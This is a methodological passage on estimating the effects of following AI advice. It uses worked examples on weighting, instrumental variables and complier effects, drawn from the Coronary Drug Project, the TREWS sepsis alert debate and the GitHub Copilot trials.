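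**Errors in reporting who followed.** Nobody checked what participants did, and a yes could mean anything from making one phone call to starting a new career. In the pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, the researchers could see each portfolio before and after the advice. They found that 81% of participants changed their portfolios but made only about half of the change the AI had suggested, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

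If participants in the British trial misremembered at random whether they had followed the advice, some followers would be counted as non-followers and vice versa, which would shrink the gap and could hide part of a real benefit. But if feeling better made people more likely to say they had followed the advice, the error would widen the gap. This could have happened, because participants reported their follow-up well-being and whether they had followed the advice in the same session. It is a weaker explanation for the early gaps, because participants gave those well-being answers weeks before anyone asked whether they had followed the advice.

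Later papers don't all make clear that these are self-reports. *Directional AI Advice* cites the trial as showing that a large majority of users follow personal advice from chatbots. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) write more accurately that people "report following" such advice.

### Who followed the advice

The trial also gives direct evidence that followers differed from non-followers in ways unrelated to what they did afterwards. In the personal-advice group, religious participants had about 1.6 times the odds of reporting that they followed the advice. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it. The researchers found no clear relationship with education or gender.

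Luettgau and colleagues also found that people with moderately severe problems followed advice most often, using a measure of severity that combined participants' own ratings with a language model's ratings of the chat. Even among people who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. This pattern could easily bias the follower gap. A moderate problem, such as a tense month at work, may ease within three weeks whatever anyone does about it, whereas a trivial problem leaves little room for improvement and a severe one may last. Followers would then improve more than non-followers even if the advice were useless. The researchers did not ask the hobby group about severity, so they could not check whether the same pattern occurred there.

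In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them more in the conversation. But users help shape these conversations, and someone who wants approval may both draw more flattery from a chatbot and be more willing to follow its advice.

The researchers calculated the follower gaps of 0.11 and 0.17 from average changes in well-being, without adjusting for age, religion, chatbot experience or the severity of the problem. They had recorded severity for most of the sample and the other three characteristics for everyone.

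## Adjusting for measured differences between followers and non-followers

The researchers in the British chatbot trial could have compared followers with non-followers of the same age, religion and chatbot experience. This kind of adjustment removes selection bias only if the recorded characteristics account for every difference that affects both who follows the advice and how people would fare without it.

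### What adjustment assumes

Let X stand for everything the careers service recorded about a user before she decided whether to take the course. Regression, matching and weighting all assume that among users with the same X, following is as good as random:

P(F = 1 | X, Y(0), Y(1)) = P(F = 1 | X)

Two users with the same savings, qualifications and work history must therefore be equally likely to take the course, even if one was about to find work anyway. Private knowledge, such as a job offer the service does not know about, breaks this assumption. The methods also need overlap, meaning that at every value of X some users take the course and some decline. If everyone with savings enrols, the service has nobody with savings to compare them with.

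Matching pairs each follower with a non-follower who has the same X, or nearly the same. Regression fits an equation that predicts the outcome from X and F, then compares its predictions for F = 1 and F = 0. Weighting counts some people more than others, so that followers and non-followers have the same mix of X. Some of these methods are more precise than others in a given case, but none can correct for a difference that nobody recorded. In *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, Dodd, White and Williamson (2017) warn that researchers typically have not measured the factors that influence both whether patients stick to a treatment and how they fare, and that some of these factors may be unmeasurable.

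### A small example of weighting

Suppose the service recommends the course to 1,000 new users, half of whom have savings. The course is taken by 400 of the 500 users with savings and 100 of the 500 without. Inverse-probability weighting gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the choice they made, given X. A course-taker with savings had an 80% chance of enrolling and gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A course-taker without savings had a 20% chance and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so she represents herself and four users without savings who declined.

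| Group | Users | Found work | Weight | Weighted users | Weighted number who found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course, savings | 400 | 280 | 1.25 | 500 | 350 |
| Took the course, no savings | 100 | 40 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Declined, savings | 100 | 60 | 5 | 500 | 300 |
| Declined, no savings | 400 | 120 | 1.25 | 500 | 150 |

Before weighting, 64% of course-takers and 36% of decliners found work, a gap of 28 percentage points. After weighting, each group represents 500 users with savings and 500 without. The job rates become 55% and 45%, so the gap falls to 10 points, and the other 18 points came from the difference in savings between the groups.

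The remaining 10 points are the effect of the course only if the assumption holds. They could instead be selection bias if, among people with equal savings, the more motivated ones enrolled.

Large weights also make an estimate depend heavily on a few people. If only five of the 500 users without savings had taken the course, each would get a weight of 100, and one of them finding a job would raise the weighted job rate by 10 points. Researchers often cap the largest weights for this reason, accepting a little bias in return for more precision.

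### When circumstances change along the way

Enrolling on a course is a single decision, but people follow many kinds of advice for months. Suppose the adviser sends each user a new task every month for a year. One user completes the tasks in January and February, then falls ill in March. Her illness stops her doing the later tasks and keeps her out of work through December. If the service recorded her health only in January, it would group her with healthy people who kept going, and some of the harm from her illness would look like a result of ignoring advice.

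Adding people's health in March to an ordinary regression creates a new problem, because the earlier tasks may have affected it. If those tasks got people out of the house and improved their health, comparing only people who were equally healthy in March would remove part of the benefit from the estimate.

Weighting can use the March information without this side effect. For each month, the service estimates the probability that a user would do what she did, given her whole record up to that point. Her weight is 1 divided by the product of these probabilities. A user with an 80% chance of completing January's task and, after a setback, a 50% chance of completing February's would get a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 if she completed both. She then stands in for similar users who dropped out. The comparison doesn't hold health fixed, so any benefit that came through better health still counts.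 But the method assumes that, in every month, continuing is as good as random among people with the same history so far.

### Heart patients who took their placebo

Evaluators can rarely check whether an adjustment has worked, because they don't know the true effect. The placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project is an exception, since a placebo should have no effect on whether people die.

Between 1966 and 1969, the Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had already had a heart attack and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of five drug treatments. One of the drugs, clofibrate, made almost no difference to five-year mortality, which was 20.0% among men assigned to it and 20.9% among men assigned to the placebo. But within the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. An analyst who saw only the clofibrate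 group might have concluded that the drug saved about one man in ten. In the placebo group, the gap was even wider, at 15.1% against 28.2%.

In 1980 the trial's researchers adjusted the placebo comparison for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, including age, smoking, blood pressure and previous heart attacks. The gap shrank only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. They concluded that the men who took their pills differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Many trial researchers took this as proof that adjusting for adherence was hopeless, and lecturers around the world still teach the result as a warning.

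Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, tried the adjustment again with newer methods. They used a copy of the data kept by Paul Canner, the trial's principal statistician, because the government's copy had become corrupted in the 1990s. They first repeated the 1980 analysis as closely as they could and got an adjusted gap of 10.9 points, slightly larger than the original.

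Murray and Hernán then changed how they handled missed visits. Clinic staff had estimated how many pills each man took by questioning him and counting his leftover capsules at visits every four months. If a man missed a visit, the 1980 researchers assumed he had taken none. But men who had just missed a visit were dying at 1.8 times the rate of those who had not, so this rule tended to label men as non-adherers because they were close to death. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward a man's last known adherence and dropped him from the analysis at his third missed visit in a row. This change, combined with a type of regression better suited to a yes-or-no outcome, reduced the adjusted gap to 7.0 points, though the new regression alone made little difference.

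Finally, they used weighting to account for changes in the men during the trial. The clinics had measured 34 of the characteristics repeatedly, 20 of them at every visit. Men took fewer pills after developing heart failure or angina, for instance, and these conditions also made them more likely to die. Weighting for these changes reduced the gap to 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

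Both changes were necessary. When Murray and Hernán kept the 1980 rule for missed visits, weighting still left a gap of 7.6 points (2.0 to 13.1). Other ways of filling in the missing visits gave gaps of 0.2 to 3.6 points. The definition of a follower can therefore matter as much as the choice of statistical method. If people stop logging in to a health app when they get sicker, counting them as non-followers would repeat the 1980 mistake. A careers service that did the same could make the opposite mistake, since some users will stop logging in because they have found a job.

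In a further analysis, Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, accounted for when each man died. They compared taking at least 80% of the pills throughout with always taking less. They stopped following a man's record once his adherence crossed 80% in either direction, and again used weights to correct for differences between men. The table shows how many more deaths per 100 men each analysis found among men with poor adherence, with 95% intervals in brackets for the reanalyses.

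| Analysis of the placebo group | No adjustment | Adjusted for starting characteristics | Also weighted for later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1980 | 13.1 | 9.4 | Not attempted |
| Repeat of the 1980 method | 14.3 (10.8 to 17.8) | 10.9 (7.5 to 14.4) | Not attempted |
| Updated method, 2016 | 11.0 (6.5 to 15.6) | 7.0 (2.7 to 11.2) | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0) |
| Survival method, 2018 | 9.6 (−7.0 to 28.9) | 1.5 (−11.0 to 16.4) | 0.01 (−12.2 to 13.2) |

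The final figure of 0.01 is weak evidence that adjustment removed the gap, because its interval is wide enough to include the original 13.1-point gap. Even before adjustment, the 2018 method could not rule out a gap of zero. This may be partly because the trial admitted only men who had taken at least 80% of their pills in a two-month trial run, so probably few had poor adherence from the start. Four other models in the same paper, which kept men in the analysis when their adherence changed, gave gaps from −0.7 to 4.5 points, also with wide intervals.

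The 2016 result is better evidence that adjustment worked, because its interval excludes the 9.4 points that the 1980 researchers could not remove. The interval still allows a remaining bias of up to 7 points, more than the benefit of many real treatments. Murray and Hernán also knew that the right answer was close to zero. Someone evaluating an AI adviser would not know the right answer, so they could not tell that a figure of 7.6 came from a poor rule for missed visits.

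Few evaluators have such rich data. In another heart trial, *The relationship of treatment adherence to the risk of death* reports that 13.6% of women who took less than 75% of their medication died, compared with 5.6% of the others, and that adjusting for clinical and social characteristics did not shrink the difference. Only 32 of the 505 women died, so that estimate is also rough.

A company could test its adjustment with a negative control, such as the hobby advice in the British trial. If the adjustment still leaves a gap in outcomes between followers and non-followers of that advice, the company has reason to distrust the same adjustment for other advice.

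### The dispute over a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital records and alerts clinicians when a patient may have sepsis. In 2022 its developers published a study of patients at five hospitals who had sepsis and had triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. A clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 patients but not for the other 2,657. After they adjusted for severity, test results, other illnesses and demographics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was promptly confirmed.

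Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares clinicians who followed the system's advice promptly with clinicians who did not. Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (2022) that the result was probably severely biased because the developers had not adjusted for what was already happening in the hospital when the alert appeared. Adams, Henry and Saria replied on behalf of the original study in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* (2022). Both sides had commercial interests. Two of the critics had co-founded a startup, and Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

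The central objection was that a doctor who already suspects sepsis will both confirm an alert quickly and treat the patient quickly. The alert may then appear to have caused something the doctor was about to do anyway. An order for a lactate test, a routine early step in checking for sepsis, is one sign of this suspicion. Nemati and colleagues pointed out that the study had reported how many patients in each group had high lactate, but not how many had been tested.

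Adams and colleagues checked the records and found that the critics were right about the direction of the difference. Clinicians had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 73.6% of patients with prompt confirmation and 64.6% of those without it. For blood cultures, another early step, the figures were 70.1% and 51.4%.

The critics also argued that slow responses may reflect crowded wards, late laboratory results or complicated cases, all of which could harm patients in other ways. This argument had less support in the records, where Adams and colleagues found only small differences in the number of admissions, the number of alerts and the time of day.

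To show how large the bias could be, Nemati and colleagues ran a thought experiment on records of more than 650,000 emergency visits at two other health systems. They invented an alert that fired at a random moment, then put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 into a "study arm" and everyone else with sepsis into a "control arm". The imaginary alert could not have helped anyone, yet in one health system 3.3% of the study arm died, compared with 6.4% of the control arm. In the other, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. A clear gap remained in both systems after they adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and the lactate level. It disappeared only when they adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate test.

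Adams and colleagues objected that the critics had built their conclusion into the experiment. Real clinicians would probably ignore an alert that fired at random, and the critics had no evidence for their assumptions about how clinicians respond to alerts. Every patient in the imaginary study arm had a lactate test by design, whereas the real groups differed by only 9 points. The experiment shows that such a bias can remain after an adjustment that looks careful, but not how much it affected TREWS.

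In their reply, Adams and colleagues gave a new estimate that also adjusted for earlier orders for lactate tests, blood cultures and fluids, as well as the timing of those orders, workload and time of day. The difference in mortality fell from 3.3 to 2.73 percentage points, with an interval from 1.06 to 4.52. They acknowledged that a clinician's suspicion "cannot be directly measured".

As a rough calculation, if the remaining suspicion was as unevenly spread as the orders for blood cultures, which differed by 19 percentage points between the groups, it would have to lower a patient's risk of death by about 15 points to produce the gap of 2.73. That is hard to believe, because adjusted mortality in the slower group was only about 18%. If 80% of the promptly confirmed patients had a strongly suspicious doctor and only 30% of the others did, a reduction of 5.5 points would be enough. That is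 more plausible, although the imbalance would have to exist among patients already matched on severity, test orders and everything else in the adjustment. The reply therefore makes it less likely that suspicion explains the whole difference, but suspicion could still explain a good part of it.

Even a perfect adjustment would estimate the effect of confirming an alert promptly, not the effect of installing TREWS, because some doctors would have treated the patient just as fast without an alert.

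Alerts can also reflect clinicians' suspicion. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a rival sepsis model made by Epic, a medical records company, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The version of TREWS now on sale also uses clinicians' orders as inputs, along with vital signs and laboratory results.

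### Later evidence on the same system

No randomised trial of TREWS appears to have been published. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Bayesian Health's version in April 2026, but the clearance concerned detection. *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (Innolitics, 2026) records that the company submitted a retrospective study of 7,732 hospital visits. The device flagged 79.4% of the visits with sepsis within 24 hours of onset, and 11.7% of its flags were correct. The study did not test whether flags reduce deaths.

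The company's announcement, published in Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, nevertheless credits clinicians who "act on Bayesian's alerts in time" with lowering patients' chance of dying by 18%. This figure is the 2022 comparison in relative terms. The announcement doesn't mention adjustment or the smaller figure of 15% in the reply. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeated the 18%.

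Researchers have randomised other sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of those receiving usual care. Critical Care Reviews covers a 2025 stepped-wedge trial of a simpler, rule-based alert, in which wards switched on the alert in a random order. The results of these trials do not apply to TREWS, because it uses a different model and presents its warnings differently. A hospital could test TREWS by hiding its alerts for a random share of patients.

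### What the logs leave out

In the TREWS records, an unconfirmed alert might mean that the doctor disagreed with it, was busy with another patient, was already investigating sepsis without opening the alert, or never saw it. Each of these explanations implies a different selection bias. Most logs of AI advice also omit the user's reason, because software records clicks automatically but users have to take the time to write down a reason. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and people who don't acknowledge an alert are unlikely to fill in a form explaining why. The reason is also often something that happened outside the software, such as a patient's remark or a job offer made over the phone.

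*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a community hospital. Such interviews can suggest what an evaluator should measure, but they cannot explain why clinicians followed or ignored each of several thousand alerts.

Clinical trials offer a better model. In SANAD, a trial of epilepsy drugs, researchers recorded when and why patients changed treatment, distinguishing poor seizure control from side effects. They also recorded seizures, side effects and doses over time. Dodd and colleagues explain that researchers could use these records to estimate, by weighting, how the drugs would compare if nobody had switched because of poor seizure control. When a user declines advice, an AI adviser could similarly offer a short list of reasons to choose from, such as "already doing this", "I know something you don't" and "not possible for me".

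But an evaluator can't add those reasons to X. Only people who decline advice give them, so there are no followers with the same answer to compare them with. To adjust for something by asking about it, the evaluator has to ask everyone, before the advice appears. With TREWS, doctors could record how likely they think sepsis is, which would give a direct, if imperfect, measure of the suspicion that both sides were trying to infer from test orders. The careers service could ask users whether they have an offer, how many jobs they have applied for and whether they already plan to take a course.

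The interface could also record whether the advice was on the screen and what the user did instead of following it. For advice that runs over months, the interface would need to repeat its questions about the user's circumstances, and someone would have to contact users who stop answering.

Asking doctors to rate the chance of sepsis may prompt them to look for it, with or without an alert. To test for this, an evaluator could ask a random half of the doctors and check whether their later decisions differ from those of the other half.

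## Random encouragement and the effect on the people it moves

The careers service can't record everything that leads people to take the course, however many questions it asks. Random assignment would balance the unrecorded differences too, but the service can't force people onto a course or keep them off one. It can still choose at random who gets the recommendation. This is an encouragement design, in which researchers randomise a prompt, offer or message that makes an action more likely, then let people decide whether to act.

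Suppose the service tosses a coin for each new user. Users who get heads receive the recommendation, and users who get tails use the service without it. Six months later, 52% of the heads group and 48% of the tails group have found work. This 4-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as the coin assigned them, regardless of who enrolled in the course. It measures what the service gains by sending the recommendation. It is less informative about the course itself, because only 60% of the heads group enrolled, and 20% of the tails group enrolled too.

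The recommendation therefore raised enrolment by 40 points and employment by 4. Dividing 4 by 40 gives 0.1, a 10-point rise in employment among the people whom the advice moved onto the course. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (1994), Imbens and Angrist proved that under certain conditions this ratio is the average effect of the action among compliers, the people whom the encouragement moves to act. They named it the local average treatment effect (LATE). One of their examples was the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which Angrist had used to study how military service affected men's later earnings. The estimate applied to men who would have served with a low lottery number but not with a high one.

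*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two figures separately, because a manager deciding whether to send the advice needs the 4 points, while someone asking what the course does for people who take it because they were advised to needs the 10 points.

### Four ways to respond to advice

Z is 1 if the service recommends the course to a user and 0 if it does not. D is 1 if she takes the course and 0 if she doesn't. Like her outcomes, her decision has two potential values. D(1) is what she would do with the recommendation and D(0) is what she would do without it. The possible combinations of D(1) and D(0) give the three types of user from the earlier example and a fourth, the defier.

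| Type | With the recommendation | Without the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Takes the course | Skips it |
| Always-taker | Takes the course | Takes the course |
| Never-taker | Skips it | Skips it |
| Defier | Skips it | Takes the course |

A defier might be someone who was about to enrol, heard an AI recommend it, and went off the idea.

A person's type depends partly on the encouragement. Someone who ignores an email might enrol after a phone call, which would make her a never-taker in a trial that uses emails and a complier in one that uses phone calls.

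### The assumptions

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out the argument in terms of these types in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1993), which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 1996. Small, Tan and colleagues restate the paper's five assumptions in *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014).

The careers service can itself ensure that two of these conditions hold. First, assignment must be unrelated to how users would respond or fare, which the coin toss guarantees. Second, the recommendation must change what some people do, and the enrolment figures of 60% and 20% show that it does.

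The exclusion restriction requires the recommendation to affect employment only through the course. If it also prompted people to rewrite their CVs, the estimated effect of the course would include jobs that came from better CVs. Imbens and Angrist stress that random assignment does not guarantee that the restriction holds.

The next assumption, monotonicity, rules out defiers. Suppose that 50% of users were compliers who would gain 10 points from the course, and 10% were defiers who would gain 50. The recommendation would raise enrolment by 40 points. But for every 100 users, it would add five jobs among the compliers and remove five among the defiers, so the estimated effect would be zero even though the course helps both groups. De Chaisemartin (2017) explains that when there are defiers, the usual estimate is a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers, which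 can be very misleading.

Defiers are unlikely when the encouragement only gives people an extra option. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Small and colleagues consider monotonicity plausible there because winning gave people another way to get insured and no reason to avoid it. Imbens and Angrist describe a contrasting case where two officials screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one official accepts more people overall, the stricter one will probably accept some applicants whom the lenient one would reject. A company that randomly assigned users to one of two AI advisers would face the same difficulty if each adviser recommended the course to some people whom the other would steer away from it.

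The fifth assumption is that users do not affect each other and that there is only one version of the encouragement and of the action. If advised users take jobs that unadvised users would otherwise have got, employment falls in the comparison group and the trial overstates the course's benefit. A chatbot that words its recommendation differently for each user may violate the second part of the assumption, because a user might enrol after one wording and not after another. Small and colleagues show that a weaker condition can be enough in such cases. If compliers outnumber defiers within every relevant subgroup, the ratio is still a weighted average of the subgroups' effects, with more weight on subgroups that respond more strongly to the encouragement.

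### Deriving the effect on compliers

Let a, c and n be the shares of always-takers, compliers and never-takers. The coin toss makes these shares the same in both groups, apart from chance. In the advised group, always-takers and compliers take the course, so the average outcome is

E[Y | Z = 1] = a × E[Y(1) | always-takers] + c × E[Y(1) | compliers] + n × E[Y(0) | never-takers]

In the unadvised group, only the always-takers take it:

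E[Y | Z = 0] = a × E[Y(1) | always-takers] + c × E[Y(0) | compliers] + n × E[Y(0) | never-takers]

The first and last terms are identical in the two lines. Always-takers take the course in both groups and never-takers skip it in both, and by the exclusion restriction the recommendation makes no other difference to them. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the compliers:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = c × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | compliers]

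The share of compliers can be found from enrolment. It is a + c in the advised group and a in the unadvised group, so the difference is c. Dividing by it gives

LATE = intention-to-treat effect on the outcome / rise in enrolment

In the careers service's trial, the numbers behind the ratio look like this.

| Type | Users per 100 | Find work if advised | Find work if not advised |
|---|---|---|---|
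| Always-takers | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Compliers | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| Never-takers | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Everyone | 100 | 52 | 48 |

All four extra jobs go to the 40 compliers, so their employment rate rises by 10 percentage points. The raw gap between people who took the course on advice and people who declined it was 36.7 points, more than three times as large.

The service cannot observe the rows of this table, but it can reconstruct most of them. Of every 100 unadvised users, 20 enrol and 16 of those find work. If there are no defiers, these 20 are all always-takers. Of every 100 advised users, 60 enrol and 40 of those find work. About 20 of these 60 should be always-takers, 16 of whom find work. That leaves 40 compliers, 24 of whom find work, so their job rate with the course is 60%. The same subtraction among people who did not enrol gives compliers a job rate of 50% without the course, compared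 with 30% for never-takers. The trial therefore measures part of the selection bias, since compliers' job rate would have been 20 points higher than never-takers' if neither group had taken the course.

Random encouragement cannot show how always-takers would have fared without the course or how never-takers would have fared with it, because encouragement doesn't change whether these people take it. The effect on the whole population, which was 8 points in this example, depends on both unknowns.

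The only unknown in the effect on all followers is how many always-takers would have found work without the course. If none would have, the course raised followers' job rate by 33.3 points, and if all would have, it didn't change the rate. With only the service's ordinary records, the possible values for this effect spanned 100 points. Randomising the recommendation narrows the range to 33.3 points and, in this case, also rules out the possibility that the course harmed followers on average.

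### When only assigned people can act

The 10-point estimate happens to equal the true effect on followers in this example because always-takers also gain 10 points. If they gained only 1 point, the estimate would still be 10, but the average effect on followers would be 7.

The service could estimate that 7-point effect directly if it controlled the places on the course and admitted only advised users. Nobody in the comparison group could enrol, so there would be no always-takers or defiers. Everyone who took the course would be a complier, including people who would have enrolled without advice if the course had been open. For every 100 users, the recommendation and the place together would add 4.2 jobs and 60 enrolments, and 4.2 divided by 60 is 0.07, or 7 points. Imbens and Angrist note that when nobody can take part without being assigned, this ratio gives the average effect on everyone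 who takes part. The Medicare trial described earlier had this design.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger trial of this kind, run by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. In early 2024 the company randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of its 5,940 newer customer-service agents. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and 17.9% of those with access never used the assistant.

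Over the four weeks, access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and shortened the time needed to identify a problem by 8.2%. It had no clear effect on the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Agents with lower ratings before the trial used the assistant more, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would have tended to understate the assistant's benefits.

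Alibaba's agents could use the assistant in some chats and not in others, so Ni and colleagues measured use as a share of each agent's daily chats, which averaged 28.7%. The ratio then estimates the effect of going from no use to use in every chat. A rough calculation, 0.042 divided by 0.287, gives about 0.15 rating points. But few agents came near use in every chat, and only 6.2% reached it, so the figure relies on each additional use helping as much as the last. It is also an average over agents whom the assistant affected differently. Access to the assistant lowered customers' ratings for the fifth of agents with the best prior ratings.

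### Describing people nobody can point to

If there are no defiers, an evaluator can identify some of the never-takers and always-takers. An advised user who skips the course must be a never-taker, and an unadvised user who takes it must be an always-taker. But an advised user who takes the course could be an always-taker or a complier, because nobody can see what she would have done without the advice. As *Sharp instruments for classifying compliers and generalizing causal effects* (2018) explains, researchers can estimate only the probability that a person with given traits is a complier.

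They can still describe compliers as a group. Suppose half of the service's users have been out of work for more than a year, and the recommendation raises enrolment by 60 points among them and by 20 points among everyone else. Each increase is the share of compliers in that group. The long-term unemployed therefore make up 0.5 × 60 = 30 of the 40 compliers in every 100 users, or 75%. The general rule is

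share of compliers with a trait = share of users with the trait × (rise in take-up among them / rise in take-up overall)

*Profiling Compliers in Instrumental Variables Designs* (2021) points out that this calculation requires fewer assumptions than estimating the effect. It does not require the exclusion restriction, because the advice cannot change how long someone had been unemployed before receiving it.

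For traits such as age or income, which have many values, researchers can use a weight called kappa. *Abadie's Kappa and Weighting Estimators of the Local Average Treatment Effect* (2022) gives the formula, where p is the probability of being advised (which may depend on a person's traits):

κ = 1 − D(1 − Z)/(1 − p) − (1 − D)Z/p

With a fair coin, p is 0.5. Users who did what the coin suggested get a weight of +1, and users who did the opposite get −1. In a group of 200 users, 100 are advised to enroll and 100 are not. Among the advised users, the 60 who enrolled get +1 each and the 40 who declined get −1 each. Among the unadvised users, the 20 who enrolled get −1 each and the other 80 get +1 each. The weights add up to 80, the number of compliers among the 200. The people with negative weights are known never-takers and always-takers, and they cancel out the similar people hidden among those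 with positive weights. The average age of compliers is therefore the sum of each person's age times their weight, divided by 80.

When the chance of getting the advice differs between groups, the estimate can depend on how the groups are weighted. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) shows that the usual regression gives extra weight to groups in which that chance is close to 50%. Its example uses a small piece of the Oregon data, 58 people from three-person households who answered one of three waves of a survey. The second wave contained 40% of the compliers, but the regression gave it a weight of only 15% because the chance of winning the lottery in that wave was so far from 50%. The regression estimated that Medicaid led to 2.8 extra outpatient visits in six months, whereas weighting each wave by its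 share of compliers gave 4.0. In the full sample of 23,441 people, both methods gave 1.0. A careers service that advised half its users in one town and 95% in another should check whether its estimate changes with the weighting.

### What the division costs in precision

Dividing by the change in take-up magnifies random error along with the effect. With 1,000 users in each group, the careers service's 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 2 points. Dividing by 0.4 raises the standard error to more than 5 points, so the 95% interval around the 10-point estimate would run from about −1 to 21. As a rule of thumb, a trial that raises take-up by 40 points needs about six times as many people (1/0.4²) as one in which everybody complies.

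This was a serious problem in three trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it was an AI autocomplete tool that suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer ran the trials on their own software developers, and Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The researchers measured output in pull requests, the finished pieces of work that developers submit for review.

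Microsoft emailed a randomly chosen half of its developers to say they could sign up, but only 8.5% did in the first two weeks. By the rule of thumb, a trial with that take-up would need to be about 140 times as large as one with full compliance. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%, but by April the company had also opened Copilot to the control group. Accenture added training sessions and asked managers to encourage their teams, and take-up levelled off at just over 60%. The manufacturer invited everyone within about six weeks and randomised only the order, so its early and late groups differed for a short time.

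The table gives the estimated percentage increase in weekly pull requests from adopting Copilot, with standard errors in brackets. The third column compares the change in developers' output after they adopted Copilot with the change in other developers' output over the same weeks. The last column uses random assignment as an instrument.

| Company | Developers analysed | Adopters compared with others | Using random assignment |
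|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 7.6% (2.5) | 27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | 316 | 52.7% (9.5) | 17.9% (18.7) |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 1.7% (2.5) | 54.0% (42.6) |
| All three | 4,867 | 6.2% (1.7) | 26.08% (10.3) |

The combined estimate from random assignment is 26.08%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Even with almost 5,000 developers, the trials could not distinguish a modest benefit from a very large one. More precise trials get more weight in the combined estimate, so Microsoft's trial has almost two-thirds of the weight and the manufacturer's, which had the most developers, has only about 6%. The abstract of the published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* gives the same estimate and describes each experiment as noisy.

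Comparing adopters with others gives a standard error a sixth as large as random assignment does, but it relies on the unverifiable assumption that, without Copilot, adopters' output would have changed as everyone else's did. Its estimate is lower than the one from random assignment at Microsoft and higher at Accenture. Selection bias may have lowered the estimate at Microsoft and raised it at Accenture. The gaps could also be due to chance, or Copilot may have helped compliers more or less than it helped other adopters.

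Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in adoption does not strengthen the evidence that Copilot had an effect, because the standard error grows along with the estimate. For Microsoft's first 29 weeks, Cui and colleagues report in their appendix an intention-to-treat effect of 3.91% with a standard error of 3.83, and an effect of adoption of 22.19% with a standard error of 22.02. Both the estimate and its standard error are more than five times as large for adoption.

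Microsoft's standard error in the table is smaller partly because the estimate gives more weight to weeks in which take-up differed most between the two groups. *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation* (2021) applies the same idea to people. Always-takers and never-takers add noise but no information about the effect, so giving more weight to likely compliers makes the estimate more precise. But the estimate then reflects some compliers more than others. In the Copilot trials, it reflects the heavily weighted weeks more than the rest, which matters if the tool was improving over time.

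The method also fails without good records of who acted. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot trial after laying off 42% of the participants, and nobody logged the control group's use of the tool for several months. Assuming that none of the control group had used it, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. Even good records can differ. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that permitting students to use AI raised its use by 65.9 points according to ChatGPT account activity, but by 60.9 points according to the students. Dividing the effect of permission by the second figure instead of the first would make any estimated effect of AI use 8% larger.

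Raising take-up is the surest way to gain precision. With an increase of 65.9 points, that study needed only about 2.3 times as many students as a trial with full compliance. The increase can be larger when organisations rather than individuals decide whether to act. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), a government randomised the use of an AI system's recommendations, and assignment raised compliance with them by 0.887 on a continuous measure. The medicines study estimated the effect of complying with recommendations, whereas the Copilot trials estimated the effect of starting to use a tool whose suggestions developers accepted only about a quarter of the time.

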